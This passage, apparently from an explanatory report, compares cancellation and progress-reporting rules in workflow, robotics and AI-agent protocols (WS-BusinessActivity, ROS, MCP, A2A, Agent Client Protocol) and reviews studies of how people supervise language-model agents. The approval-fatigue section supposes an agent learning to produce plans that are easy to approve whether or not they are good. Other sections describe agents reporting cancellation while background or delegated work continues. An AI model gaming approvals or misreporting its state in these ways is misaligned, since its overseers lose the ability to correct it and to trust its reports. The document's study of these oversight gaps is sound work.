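The delegator also learns more from the three messages for a participant in difficulty than it did from FIPA's *failure*. A supplier that is no longer needed can send Exit, and one that runs out of stock can send CannotComplete. In both cases, the coordinator knows there is nothing to clean up, but after Fail, somebody has to find out what the participant did. The committee added Fail as a reply to Cancel only in September 2006, after OASIS correspondence about participants that try to cancel but do not succeed.

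Under an *atomic outcome*, the coordinator must direct all participants to close or all of them to compensate, much as in a saga, while a *mixed outcome* lets it decide for each participant separately. If the shop had registered each refund as its own participant, it could send Close for the 130 correct refunds, Compensate for the 20 wrong ones and Cancel for the 40 wrong entries not yet paid, while the other 210 went ahead. But each successful refund would need three messages (Completed, Close and Closed), or 1,200 if all 400 on the list succeeded. Coordinators also don't have to support mixed outcomes.

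WS-BusinessActivity has no message for pausing work, but in one of its two versions the coordinator supplies the work in separate requests and sends Complete when there will be no more. The shop could request one batch at a time and delay the next request while it corrected the list. The shop could also set an expiry time, after which the coordinator may cancel or compensate the activity, and a participant that has not already decided to complete may leave. Either side can send GetStatus to learn the other's state, but the reply does not include the number of refunds the agent has paid.

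### WS-HumanTask: controls for work assigned to people

Business software also assigns work to people, who may go on holiday or find that a colleague is better placed to do it. OASIS's *Web Services – Human Task* (WS-HumanTask, 2010) defines operations for managing this work. A task's *potential owners* can claim it, and its *actual owner* is responsible for doing it. A *business administrator* oversees tasks of a particular type, and the *initiator* is whoever created the task.

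| Operation | Effect | Roles with permission include |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | makes the caller the actual owner | potential owners |
| Stop | ends work for now, but leaves the task with its owner | actual owner, administrator |
| Suspend, resume | pauses the task, then returns it to its earlier state | actual owner, administrator; potential owners if nobody has claimed it |
| Suspend until | pauses the task for a set period or until a set time | the same as for suspend |
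| Release | returns the task to the potential owners | actual owner, administrator |
| Delegate | makes a named person the actual owner | potential owners, actual owner, administrator |
| Forward | replaces the caller with another person or group among the potential owners | actual owner, administrator; potential owners if nobody has claimed it |
| Skip | ends a task that is no longer needed, if its designer allowed skipping | initiator, actual owner, administrator |
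| Set priority | changes the task's priority | actual owner, administrator |
| Complete, fail | ends the task with a result or a fault | actual owner |

The names can mislead a programmer who knows other protocols. *Stop* leaves the task open, so the same person can start it again later. *Skip* ends the task without a result, and the software treats this as an acceptable outcome.

The two kinds of suspension let a supervisor choose whether a hold ends automatically. The shop would use *suspend* while its list is wrong, and *suspend until* for a task that only has to wait for the bank to open.

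Most of these operations are for the people doing or overseeing the work. The program that requested the task can signal the task to exit through a separate coordination protocol. Neither method physically prevents a person from continuing. If a clerk has already opened the bank's website, suspending the task in the workflow software won't block the next payment unless the bank's system checks the task's state.

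### ROS actions: goals, feedback and cancellation

The Robot Operating System (ROS) is open-source software for connecting the programs that run a robot. Its *actions* are for jobs that take time. In an example from ROS's *About Actions*, a program sends a robot to a waypoint, receives feedback on its progress and can cancel the journey. The delegator is the action client and the delegatee is the action server.

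The design article by Biggs, Perron and Loretz (2019) uses dishwashing as an example. The *goal* includes whether to spend extra time cleaning. While working, the server sends *feedback* with the percentage complete and the number of dishes cleaned so far. At the end, the *result* contains the total number cleaned. The server's programmer decides how often to send feedback, so a client cannot assume that a robot is stuck just because it has sent none recently.

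A goal that the server has accepted is always in one of six states:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| accepted | the server has taken the goal but not started it |
| executing | work is under way |
| canceling | the client has asked to cancel, and the server has accepted the request |
| succeeded | the server achieved the goal |
| canceled | the work ended because of a cancel request |
| aborted | the server ended the work without a cancel request |

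The last three states are terminal. *Canceling* is useful because a robot often can't stop safely at once. For example, an arm carrying a stack of plates may have to put them down first. Biggs and colleagues let the server finish such shutdown operations before it returns the result. Meanwhile, the client can see that the server has accepted the cancel request but the work has not yet ended.

The server can also refuse to cancel. Docs.rs' *rclrs 0.7.0*, documentation for a library that connects Rust programs to ROS, lists four replies to a cancel request: the server will try to cancel, it will not try, it does not know the goal, or the goal has already ended. The first reply commits the server to an attempt, which an MCP server's acknowledgement does not. The second is an explicit refusal, which FIPA's cancel exchange lacked.

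Refusing to cancel can be sensible if, for example, stopping would leave a robot in the middle of a road. But it can also happen because the programmer didn't write a function to decide which cancel requests to accept. In the Python library documented in ROS's *rclpy.action.server module*, the default function rejects them all.

One request can cancel several goals. *action_msgs* (Perron, Knese and Hidalgo) lets a client select goals by identifier, by timestamp or by both. A delegator that discovers at noon that its morning instructions were wrong can therefore cancel them all without listing each one.

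A cancelled goal still has a result, which can contain whatever data the programmer chooses. The dishwashing robot can report that it cleaned 12 dishes before it stopped, and a refund agent built in the same way could list the customers it had paid. The client should ask for the result as soon as the server accepts the goal, because the server may later discard the result to free memory. The default time limit for keeping a result is 10 seconds in recent ROS documentation for the Python library.

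ROS actions have no standard request to pause, change or compensate for a goal. If the robot has put the wrong plates in the cupboard, the client has to send a new goal to take them out.

### When a cancel crosses a completion notice

A delegator may send a cancel message just as the delegatee finishes the work. FIPA's *inform-done* is then ambiguous, but WS-BusinessActivity has separate messages and states for completion and cancellation.

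Suppose the shop acts as coordinator and has registered a batch of 50 refunds as one participant. It sends Cancel at noon, and messages take two seconds to arrive. In the first case, the agent is still working when Cancel arrives:

| Time | Event | State in the agent's records | State in the shop's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | shop sends Cancel | Active | Canceling |
| 12:00:02 | Cancel arrives | Canceling | Canceling |
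| 12:00:10 | agent has reversed the refunds it made, and sends Canceled | Ended | Canceling |
| 12:00:12 | Canceled arrives | Ended | Ended |

Once the agent's state is Canceling, the rules forbid it to send Completed. The shop can therefore read Canceled as a report that the refunds do not stand. In the second case, the agent finishes one second before Cancel arrives:

| Time | Event | State in the agent's records | State in the shop's records |
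|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | shop sends Cancel | Active | Canceling |
| 12:00:01 | agent finishes and sends Completed | Completed | Canceling |
| 12:00:02 | Cancel arrives; agent sends Completed again | Completed | Canceling |
| 12:00:03 | first Completed arrives | Completed | Completed |

For two seconds, the shop's records show a batch that the agent is cancelling, while the agent's show 50 finished refunds. The rules settle this conflict in the agent's favour. The agent responds to the late Cancel only by repeating its notice, and the shop returns to its state before sending Cancel and accepts the completion.

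The shop can still undo the refunds because Completed is not a terminal state. The agent has to wait for Close or Compensate, so it must keep whatever it needs to reverse the batch. If the task ended at completion, the shop would have to arrange the reversal as a new task.

In OASIS's *Issue 093*, committee member Ram Jeyaraman asked which of the two messages the coordinator should send after this race. Compensate seems the natural choice because the coordinator had already tried to cancel, but the decision to cancel may have changed since. OASIS's record of the issue contains no proposed resolution, and the November 2006 draft still allows either message, so the delegator's software must be able to choose between them. A program that treats every Completed as a success would close a batch that the shop had just tried to stop.

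ROS resolves the same race through the server's replies. If the robot has already finished, the server replies that the goal has ended, and the client can read the result to see how it ended. If the server accepts the cancel first, the goal enters *canceling*, and the client has to wait for the final status because the goal may still end in a state other than *canceled*. The action has no step for reversing the outcome in either case.

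Longer delays can defeat even the more careful design. Suppose that in the second case the shop receives Completed and decides to keep the refunds, and its Close message reaches the agent before the much-delayed Cancel. The agent replies Closed and deletes its record of the activity, but the network loses the reply. When Cancel finally arrives, the 2006 rules require the agent to answer Canceled because it no longer has that record. The shop therefore receives a message that the refunds were cancelled, although they still stand. The shop's own state table classes this message as invalid at that point.

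*Model-Checking Web Services Business Activity Protocols* (Marques, Ravn and colleagues, 2013) looked for such failures with UPPAAL, a program that searches the states a system can reach. It found that both versions of WS-BusinessActivity could reach invalid states unless the network delivered every message in the order sent. With the paper's proposed repairs, the version in which the participant decides when its work is complete worked even if the network lost, duplicated or reordered messages, but the version in which the coordinator decides still needed messages to arrive in order. The paper tested models of the published rules, so a company's software might avoid these errors or contain others.

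Changing the rules cannot make a participant respond. In the software covered by Red Hat's *WS-BA Recovery*, if a participant does not respond to Cancel or Compensate, the coordinator logs a warning and continues. The shop may never discover that a wrong refund has not been reversed unless somebody reads the log.

### Steps that nobody planned

A long transaction is a saga only if someone can write it as a sequence of smaller transactions. The jeweller's designer could put the engraving last because they knew all four steps before the first order arrived. An agent that chooses its steps as it works may send an email or sign a contract before it discovers that a later step is impossible.

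Designers could attach compensations to an agent's tools instead of to a complete plan. A payment tool might include a refund operation, and a booking tool a cancellation. Ordinary software could then record each call and, if the task failed, run the compensations in reverse order. It could also require a person's approval for any call that has no compensation. Designers would need to predict which tools the agent might use, but not the order of the steps.

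Some compensations depend on more than the tool, however. Suppose an agent lowers a product's price from 50 to 40, and an employee later changes it to 45. A compensation that restores the old value would set the price to 50 and erase the employee's correction. The software must therefore check for later changes, and somebody has to decide what the price should now be.

The agent could work out its own compensation in such cases, but it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the original mistake. For example, if the refund agent still has the wrong list of duplicate charges, it may reverse the correct refunds and leave the wrong ones in place. WS-BusinessActivity would still let it report Compensated.

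## MCP and A2A, 2024 to 2026: the task messages of language-model agents

Many agents that choose their steps as they work are language models connected to other software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects them to tools, and A2A connects them to other agents. A single job can use both. An office's agent might use A2A to hand bookkeeping to an outside agent, which uses MCP to call its own accounting tools.

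Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 with one notice for reporting progress on a request and another for cancelling it. The version of 25 November 2025 added experimental tasks for long-running work, which the Tasks extension replaced in 2026. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation in June. The protocol later moved to the Agentic AI Foundation. AuthZed's *Agent-to-agent (A2A) communication* dates version 1.0 to 12 March 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, that version renamed the protocol's methods, so a description from 2025 may use *message/send* for what is now *SendMessage*.

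The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* reports wide support for A2A after its first year. The number of supporters does not show how many use A2A for long tasks or have ever needed to cancel one.

### Starting and following an MCP task

A client can wait for a short tool call to finish, but many programs drop a connection that stays open for more than a few seconds. The Model Context Protocol therefore lets a server answer a tool call with a task, whose identifier the client can use to request the result later. The identifier still works if the client crashes and restarts.

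Suppose an office assistant calls a tool that imports 10,000 customer records. The assistant declares in its request that it can handle tasks, but the server alone decides whether to create one. If the server returns an ordinary result instead, the client never gets a task identifier and can't use any of these messages:

| Message | Sender | Purpose | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| tasks/get | client | ask how the task stands | the task's state and related information |
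| tasks/update | client | answer questions from the server | empty acknowledgement |
| tasks/cancel | client | ask the server to stop | empty acknowledgement |
| notifications/tasks | server | report how the task stands, without waiting for tasks/get | none |

The client has to subscribe to the notifications, and the server may decline to send them. Without notifications, the client polls by sending tasks/get at intervals. The server suggests how often to poll and may limit a client that polls more often.

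Both tasks/get and the notifications give the task's state, and some states come with further information:

| State | What the server adds |
|---|---|
| working | nothing |
| input required | the questions that the client has not yet answered |
| completed | the result |
| failed | the error |
| cancelled | nothing |

In any state, the server may include a status message, such as "6,000 of 10,000 records imported". The text has no fixed format, so a client can show it to a person but can't count on extracting a number from it. A server can send MCP's older progress notices during a short tool call, but the Model Context Protocol extension does not support them on tasks, which can run for hours.

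A cancelled task has no result, which matters if the server stops the import partway. The client needs to know which 6,000 records are already in the database, but the server can list them only in the status message. In ROS, a cancelled goal still has a result. An MCP server could end the task as completed and explain in the result that it stopped early, but then the task's state would not show that the client had cancelled it.

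The server also sets how long it will keep its record of the task. After this time it may mark the task as failed and later delete the record. The extension does not require the work itself to stop, so a client may see "failed" for an import that is still running.

The 2025 version of tasks let a client request a list of them, but the extension does not, partly because a badly restricted list could reveal one client's tasks to another. A client that loses a task's identifier can therefore no longer check on the task or cancel it, so the extension recommends that clients keep identifiers in permanent storage. It also requires servers to make identifiers hard to guess, because a server may let anyone who has a task's identifier use it. On such a server, anyone who obtained the identifier might be able to cancel the import.

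### Answering an MCP server's questions

During the import, the server finds two customers with the same number and needs a decision on which record to keep. It changes the task's state to *input required* and attaches the question, labelled with a key such as "duplicate-1". The client receives the question the next time it polls, shows it to a person, and sends the answer in tasks/update with the same key. The server then returns the task to *working*. If there were several questions, the client could send some of the answers first, and the task would wait for the rest.

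A server must not use a key twice in the same task, so that it does not match a late answer to the wrong question. The client must treat a question with the same caution as any other request from that server, since a question about an import could be an attempt to obtain private information.

A tasks/update message contains only the task's identifier and answers to the server's questions, so it can't change a task by itself. If the assistant discovers that it has supplied last year's customer file, the message has no field for the correction, and servers should ignore an answer with a key the assistant made up.

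A tool's designer could get around this by having the server pause after every 1,000 records and request instructions on whether to continue and with which file. This would work like Smith's generator-style control, in which a contractor paused after each result. But a client can't add such pauses to a tool whose designer left them out.

### Cancelling an MCP task

The assistant's other option is tasks/cancel, which contains only the task's identifier. It has no field for giving a reason or asking the server to finish the current group of records first. The server must acknowledge the request but need not stop the work, and its acknowledgement is the same whether it has stopped, will stop later or will ignore the request.

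The Model Context Protocol's guide for programmers is firmer than the protocol's rules. The guide advises them to honour cancellations "when possible", although it also describes the *cancelled* state as "not always honored". A client can't tell from the protocol which servers follow this advice, so it should keep polling after the acknowledgement if it needs to know whether the import stopped.

### States and reports in A2A

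An A2A client starts by sending a message. As A2A's *Life of a Task* explains, the agent can answer a simple request directly or create a task. A task in version 1.0 has these states:

| State | Meaning | Terminal? |
|---|---|---|
| submitted | the agent has acknowledged the task | no |
| working | the agent is processing it | no |
| input required | the agent needs more information to proceed | no |
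| authentication required | the agent needs authentication to proceed | no |
| completed | the task finished successfully | yes |
| failed | the task finished with an error | yes |
| canceled | the task ended early because of a cancellation | yes |
| rejected | the agent has decided not to do the task | yes |

All the interruptions in this list come from the agent. The list has no state for a task that the client has put on hold, and none like ROS's *canceling* for a task that is still shutting down.

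Some software also reports fewer states than the protocol defines. Corti, a company whose agents use A2A, offers two ways to connect to them, one of which reports both *rejected* and *authentication required* as *failed*, with an explanation in the status message. A client that read only the state would treat a task as over when the agent was waiting for permission to continue.

The client can follow a task in three ways:

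| Method | How it works | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Polling | the client asks for the task's current state | news may arrive late, and many requests may find no change |
| Streaming | the agent reports events over an open connection as they happen | optional for the agent; a client that disconnects may miss messages |
| Push notifications | the agent sends updates to a web address supplied by the client | optional for the agent, which may give up after repeated failures |

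Agents declare in their agent cards whether they support streaming and push notifications. Several clients can follow the same task by streaming, and the agent must send all of them the same events in the same order. A manager and an auditor could therefore watch one job without interfering with each other.

A2A distinguishes messages from artifacts, which are the task's outputs. An agent may keep only some of its messages, so the specification forbids clients to rely on them for critical information. Artifacts stay attached to the task, and an agent can send an artifact in pieces while it works. An agent translating a 300-page manual could deliver each chapter as it finished, much like an interim report in the contract net. If the client cancelled after chapter four, the task could still contain the first four chapters, which is more than an MCP server can attach to a cancelled task.

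The client first needs the task's identifier, but the specification is inconsistent about when the agent sends it. One passage requires the agent to answer the first message immediately. According to another, the agent waits until the task ends or is interrupted, unless the client has requested an immediate reply. Under the second rule, a client that had not requested one would receive the identifier of an uninterrupted translation only after the agent had finished it. The client could search for the task sooner with ListTasks, which returns the tasks the client can access, or avoid the problem by streaming, since a stream begins with the task.

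### Messages to a running A2A task

The A2A specification explicitly allows clients to send further instructions for an ongoing task, whereas in MCP they have to wait for a question. If the client notices halfway through the translation that the agent is using the wrong German word for "valve", it can send a message with the task's identifier and the correct word.

Corrections are more useful with language models than they were in the contract net, where a correction worked only if a programmer had written a procedure to handle it. A translation agent that uses a language model may understand a correction that nobody anticipated.

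However, the rule permits agents to accept additional messages during a task but does not require them to. An agent that accepts the correction might apply it to the remaining chapters, go back and change the earlier ones, or read it only after finishing. A2A has no message type for a correction and no standard reply for reporting where the correction takes effect. The client would have to ask in ordinary language and then check the chapters. If the agent follows the default rule about waiting, its reply to the correction may not arrive until the whole translation is done.

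Once a task reaches a terminal state, the client has to request any further changes in a new task. An earlier edition of A2A's *Life of a Task*, from July 2025, advises agents to give the revised output the same name as the original. It makes clients responsible for tracking which version is current, because a client may reject a revision. If the client doesn't specify which version to revise and the agent can't work it out, the agent can ask the client.

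### Cancelling an A2A task

CancelTask contains the task's identifier and an open field for other information. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for Google's own A2A service, lists the same fields. The client could put a reason or a preferred stopping point in the open field, but A2A defines no format for either, so another company's agent might ignore them.

If the agent returns the task as *canceled*, it is reporting that the task has ended. If the task is still *working*, the agent may or may not have begun shutting down, and the client has to check again later.

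An A2A agent that can't cancel a task returns TaskNotCancelableError. The specification's examples are tasks that have already completed, failed or been canceled, but it also allows for agents that don't support cancellation at the task's current stage. The client should therefore check the task's state after this error. If the task is still *working*, the request failed and the work is continuing. The error is then closer to an explicit refusal than anything in MCP.

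Clients can safely repeat a cancellation if they don't receive a reply, because the second request has no additional effect. If the agent has already canceled the task and deleted its record, it may answer the second request with TaskNotFoundError. But an incorrect task identifier can produce the same error, so a client that sends the wrong one might treat the task as ended when it is still running.

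Some agents can't cancel tasks. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, includes a sample agent whose cancel function only raises the error "cancel not supported". That is reasonable for a demonstration that just returns a greeting, but a programmer could start from the same code to build an agent that works for hours. The agent card's list of capabilities has entries for streaming and push notifications but none for cancellation, so a client may discover the problem only when it tries to stop the work.

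### Tasks that an A2A agent passes on

In the bookkeeping example, the outside agent uses an MCP tool to do part of the work. If the office sends CancelTask, the agent can end its own task and send tasks/cancel to the accounting server. The definition of CancelTask covers only the task the client names and does not require the agent to stop work it has delegated. Smith's contractors, by contrast, terminated their outstanding subcontracts when a manager ended the main contract.

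The office can't easily do this itself, because A2A tasks have no standard field for a parent task and the office can't see which tools or other agents the bookkeeping agent is using. If the bookkeeping agent reports its task as *canceled* without contacting the accounting server, the office has no sign that entries are still appearing in its accounts.

BIAN's *Integration Guide* similarly argues that if a coordinating agent is compromised, A2A provides no way to stop all of its subordinate agents at once, so somebody has to find each one. BIAN promotes its own protocol as the solution and has an interest in making the gap look large, but the definition of CancelTask is consistent with this criticism.

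Requests for permission have a clearer route in A2A. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), an agent that needs authorization can interrupt its task, and the request passes back along the chain of delegation until it reaches someone who can decide. The A2A specification deliberately does not define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. If the office lets its bookkeeper make one payment, A2A therefore has no standard way to limit the permission to that payment or withdraw it afterwards. AGNTCY presents its own identity system for agents as a way to fill this gap.

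### Permission and cancellation in the Agent Client Protocol

The Agent Client Protocol connects agents to the programs through which people use them. These clients are typically code editors, according to *agent-client-protocol 0.4.4*. Because a programmer is often watching, the protocol's messages describe the work in much more detail than those of MCP or A2A.

*Prompt Turn* describes version 1 of the Agent Client Protocol. After the programmer sends a prompt, the agent can report its plan, the status of each step, each use of a tool, how much text the model is processing and what the session has cost so far. Before using a tool, the agent may send a permission request, which the programmer can grant or deny. This resembles level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts only after a person approves. But the protocol lets the agent decide when permission is necessary,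 so an agent can use tools without the programmer's approval.

The programmer can stop the work at any time with *session/cancel*. Suppose the agent is running a set of tests and has also asked for permission to delete a folder:

1. The editor sends *session/cancel* and marks all unfinished tool calls as cancelled.
2. It answers the open permission request with "cancelled", so the agent is not left waiting.
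3. The agent should stop its model requests and tools as soon as possible. It may still send updates, such as the last test results.
4. Once everything has stopped, the agent must end the turn with the stop reason "cancelled".

The reply in step 4 means that the work has ended, whereas an MCP server's acknowledgement means only that the request arrived. The protocol requires agents to catch the errors that interrupted software often produces, so that the editor can recognise a successful cancellation. But the editor marks the tests as cancelled in step 1, before the agent has stopped them, so the programmer may briefly see "cancelled" beside a command that is still changing files.

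The other stop reasons show whether the agent finished, refused to continue, reached its text limit or made too many model requests. An editor could, for instance, offer to continue after a limit but not after a refusal.

In version 1 of the Agent Client Protocol, the agent's answer to a prompt also marks the end of the turn. The protocol's developers found this too restrictive. According to their explanation of version 2, they wanted programmers to be able to queue further prompts or steer the agent while it worked, and agents to be able to report on work that no prompt had started. In version 2, the answer therefore confirms only that the agent has accepted the prompt. The agent separately reports whether it is *running*, *idle* or waiting for the user to act.

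The change complicates cancellation. According to Agent Client Protocol's *Prompt Lifecycle*, these states cover only foreground work, and background activity may continue while the agent is *idle*. An agent that reports *idle* with the stop reason "cancelled" has therefore confirmed only that its foreground work is over.

Agent Client Protocol's *Cancellation* also covers answers that arrive too late. If the programmer approves the folder's deletion while the work is being cancelled, the agent should ignore the approval once cancellation is complete instead of restarting the work.

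### Why the designers left control to the server

Version 2 also has a general message for cancelling a single request, but agents and editors don't have to support it. The designers explain that some programs can do only one thing at a time, so they can't read a cancellation until they have finished the work that the sender wanted to stop. A program that supports the message is allowed but not required to cancel nested activities too.

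A related reason in MCP and A2A is that the work may finish before the cancellation takes effect. In A2A, a task may also be at a stage where the agent can't cancel it. A2A is also designed to let agents cooperate without revealing how they work, so the client may not know what an orderly stop would involve. For example, a bookkeeping agent halfway through a transfer between two accounts can judge better than the client whether to finish it.

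MCP's designers let the server decide when to create a task, mainly for practical reasons. The client doesn't need to find out in advance which tools are slow or add a special instruction to each request. Many servers also pass work to an outside system that already has its own job identifiers, and the server can create a task when it submits the job. The server can't offer a way to stop a job if the outside system doesn't have one.

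These are good reasons not to promise that every cancellation will succeed, but they don't explain why an MCP server that has decided to continue may send the same acknowledgement as one that is about to stop. A ROS server can reply that it will not try to cancel, and an MCP server could do the same without being any better able to stop work. A program that can never process a cancellation could also say so before it accepts a task, and the delegator could then choose another program or hand over the work in smaller parts.

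## How people interrupt and steer language-model agents

People who work with an agent directly often have more ways to control it than MCP or A2A provides. The company that builds the agent may also build the screen on which people use it, so it can add a pause button or an editable plan without waiting for a standard message. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 publicly available agent systems and grouped their interface features into six patterns:

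| Pattern | What the user can do | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning, plans and actions | follow the agent's steps, live or afterwards | the stated reasoning may not match what the agent's behaviour depends on |
| Transfer of control | pause or stop the agent, or take over | actions in progress may need finishing or reversing |
| Watch mode | supervise directly while the agent handles sensitive pages, such as a bank's website | the user may be present but inattentive |
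| User-defined rules | set how the agent acts and when it must ask for approval | the agent may misread an ambiguous rule |
| Editable memory | correct or delete what the agent has stored | developers may hide the option deep in a settings menu |
| Visible sandbox | see that the agent is working in a closed-off environment, and ideally whether anything has leaked out | a poor measure of leaks may give false reassurance |

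Feng and his co-authors want regulators to require these features so that developers can't remove them for convenience or under market pressure. They analyze how the features work and what could go wrong, but don't measure how much control users gain from them.

### Editing the plan, taking over and checking the result

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, combines several of these controls. Its lead agent, the Orchestrator, directs other agents that browse the web, run code and handle files. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, give the example of an employee who wants to book a shuttle to work:

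1. The Orchestrator displays a plan. The employee corrects the booking link and the pick-up point, then accepts the plan. The agents do nothing until then.
2. While the agents work, the employee interrupts, chooses a different seat in the agents' browser and hands back control.
3. The system asks the employee to enter payment details and approve the booking.
4. Afterwards, the employee traces the agents' actions to check that they booked the right shuttle.

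The plan is a list of instructions in ordinary language. A computer program would allow more complicated plans, but many users couldn't read or edit one. Mozannar and his co-authors expected that having users review the plan first would save time, because a misunderstanding is easier to correct before the agents have spent hours acting on it.

The Orchestrator can also delegate a step to the user, but it should do so only to ask for clarification or help, and only after the other agents have failed. The researchers chose this rule by trying out the system because they had no data on when to interrupt someone. They suggested that tests with simulated users could help them choose a better one. The rule misses mistakes that an agent doesn't notice, such as booking the wrong shuttle. The employee may catch that mistake at the approval in step 3 if they read the details.

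Supervising agents is harder when several tasks are in progress. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once, some of which caused errors. Some participants changed the plan after the system had already given its final answer. A change that late can still work for a search, which the agents can run again, but not for a payment they have already made.

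### Stop at once, finish the step or roll back

A user who presses pause may catch the agent halfway through a step. Feng and colleagues point out that the system could abort immediately, finish the step or roll back what it has done. Suppose an agent is moving a meeting of six people from Tuesday to Thursday, and its user presses pause after it has cancelled the old invitation but before it has sent the new one:

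- If the agent stops at once, it can't do any more damage, but nobody has the meeting in their calendar.
- If it finishes the step, the calendars are consistent again. But if the user paused because Thursday was the wrong day, six people now have the wrong invitation.
- If it rolls back, it restores the Tuesday meeting, which may clash with something one of the six has arranged since the cancellation.

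The best choice depends on why the user paused, and a plain pause button doesn't convey a reason. For a calendar, the software could stop at once and then offer the other two options.

How easily a user can interrupt an agent also depends on how the agent works. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) compares agents that use a mouse and keyboard with agents that run commands. A command can do the work of many clicks, so it is often more efficient and easier to record, but each mistake can do more harm. If an agent deletes files one click at a time, its user may be able to stop it after the third, but may have no chance to interrupt a single command that deletes a thousand.

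When a user takes over and then hands control back, the agent's information may be out of date. Magentic-UI therefore asks users to tell the agent about any changes they have made. If the employee changes the shuttle seat and forgets to mention it, the agent may change it back.

### How developers supervise coding agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, drafted plans with it and divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately.

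The participating developers rarely watched the agent work. Most never read its reasoning as it appeared, and some noticed trouble only from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Two participants described correcting an agent mid-task as inefficient or unreliable. One of them found that the agent did not recover even when given the right information, so this developer would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

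Restarting is a reasonable way to correct an agent that has only edited a few files, because the developer can discard the edits. Restarting would not suit the refund agent, which might then pay some customers twice.

Developers put more effort into reviewing the finished code, but they took shortcuts. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output, or trusted the agent when they didn't know the programming language. Asking for a correction also created more work, because the agent might change other parts of the code and the developer would have to review everything again.

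Twelve of the 17 participants worked for the same company as the researchers, and most of the 17 gave their agents fairly small tasks. The researchers suspected that this was why they saw so little monitoring. People whose agents run for hours may need to watch them more closely.

### Testing corrections in mid-task

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents respond to new instructions. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, uses 165 tasks on copies of websites such as an online shop and a discussion forum. Each task pairs an incomplete or incorrect request with a later message that adds a requirement, corrects a mistake or withdraws a detail.

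The researchers first let the agent work through the original request and counted its actions. They then replayed the run and inserted the message after 60% of those actions. They judged success by what the user wanted in the end.

These are the results when the message added a requirement:

| Model | Tasks completed without the message | Tasks completed with the message | Tasks completed only without the message | Average extra output with the message, in tokens |
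|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 | 91 | 1 | 138 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 73 | 4 | 671 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 63 | 3 | 1,699 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19 | 49 | 5 | 186 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 44 | 2 | 38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 14 | 36 | 5 | 89 |

The messages helped every model and rarely caused a model to fail a task it would otherwise have completed. The best model still failed 74 of the 165 tasks. Most successes came within about ten actions of the message, so an agent that had not recovered by then rarely recovered later.

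Agents that didn't receive the message almost always failed when it corrected a mistake, but many succeeded when it withdrew a detail. For withdrawn details, the main benefit of receiving the message was finishing sooner.

The comparison doesn't show whether agents failed because they handled the interruption badly or because the task was hard, since the uninterrupted agents never received the full request. An agent that failed after a correction might also have failed with perfect instructions from the start. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

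The benchmark leaves out the hardest kind of correction, because Zou and colleagues designed the messages not to invalidate any progress the agent had already made. No agent had to reverse anything like the 20 wrong refunds or work out which of its earlier actions should stand.

### How often people approve and interrupt

Usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggests that experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new users do, even though they also more often let it act without manual approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over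 40% among those with 750 sessions.

Anthropic concluded that experienced users had moved from approving each action to stepping in when something went wrong. This is plausible, but the figures could have other explanations. An agent that doesn't pause for approval gives its user more chances to interrupt within a turn. People who reach 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start. A count of interruptions also doesn't show whether users caught the most harmful mistakes.

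Anthropic also used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% when users changed their requirements. MCP's tasks/update cannot deliver unprompted corrections.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of turns that Claude Code ended itself, it offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% and asked for approval or confirmation in 11%. Anthropic acknowledged that these figures don't show that the agent asked at the right moments.

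### Approval fatigue

Frequent requests for approval may weaken the supervision they are supposed to provide. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this happens in several ways:

- The user has to pursue their own goal while judging a stream of plans, tool calls and explanations that arrives faster than they can read it.
- After approving many requests, the user stops paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue.
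- The user does less of the work themselves, and so loses the skill and familiarity needed to recognise a mistake.
- If developers train the agent on users' approvals, the agent may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve, whether or not they are good.

The user can still stop the agent at any time, but is less and less likely to know when to. More status reports would not necessarily help, because the user needs attention and skill to judge those too.

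Users sometimes approve an agent's requests without paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so this figure proves little by itself. But Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

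The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose, so they may have been more careless than ordinary users. They also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it was promoting an automated alternative, but the decline within sessions is consistent with approval fatigue.

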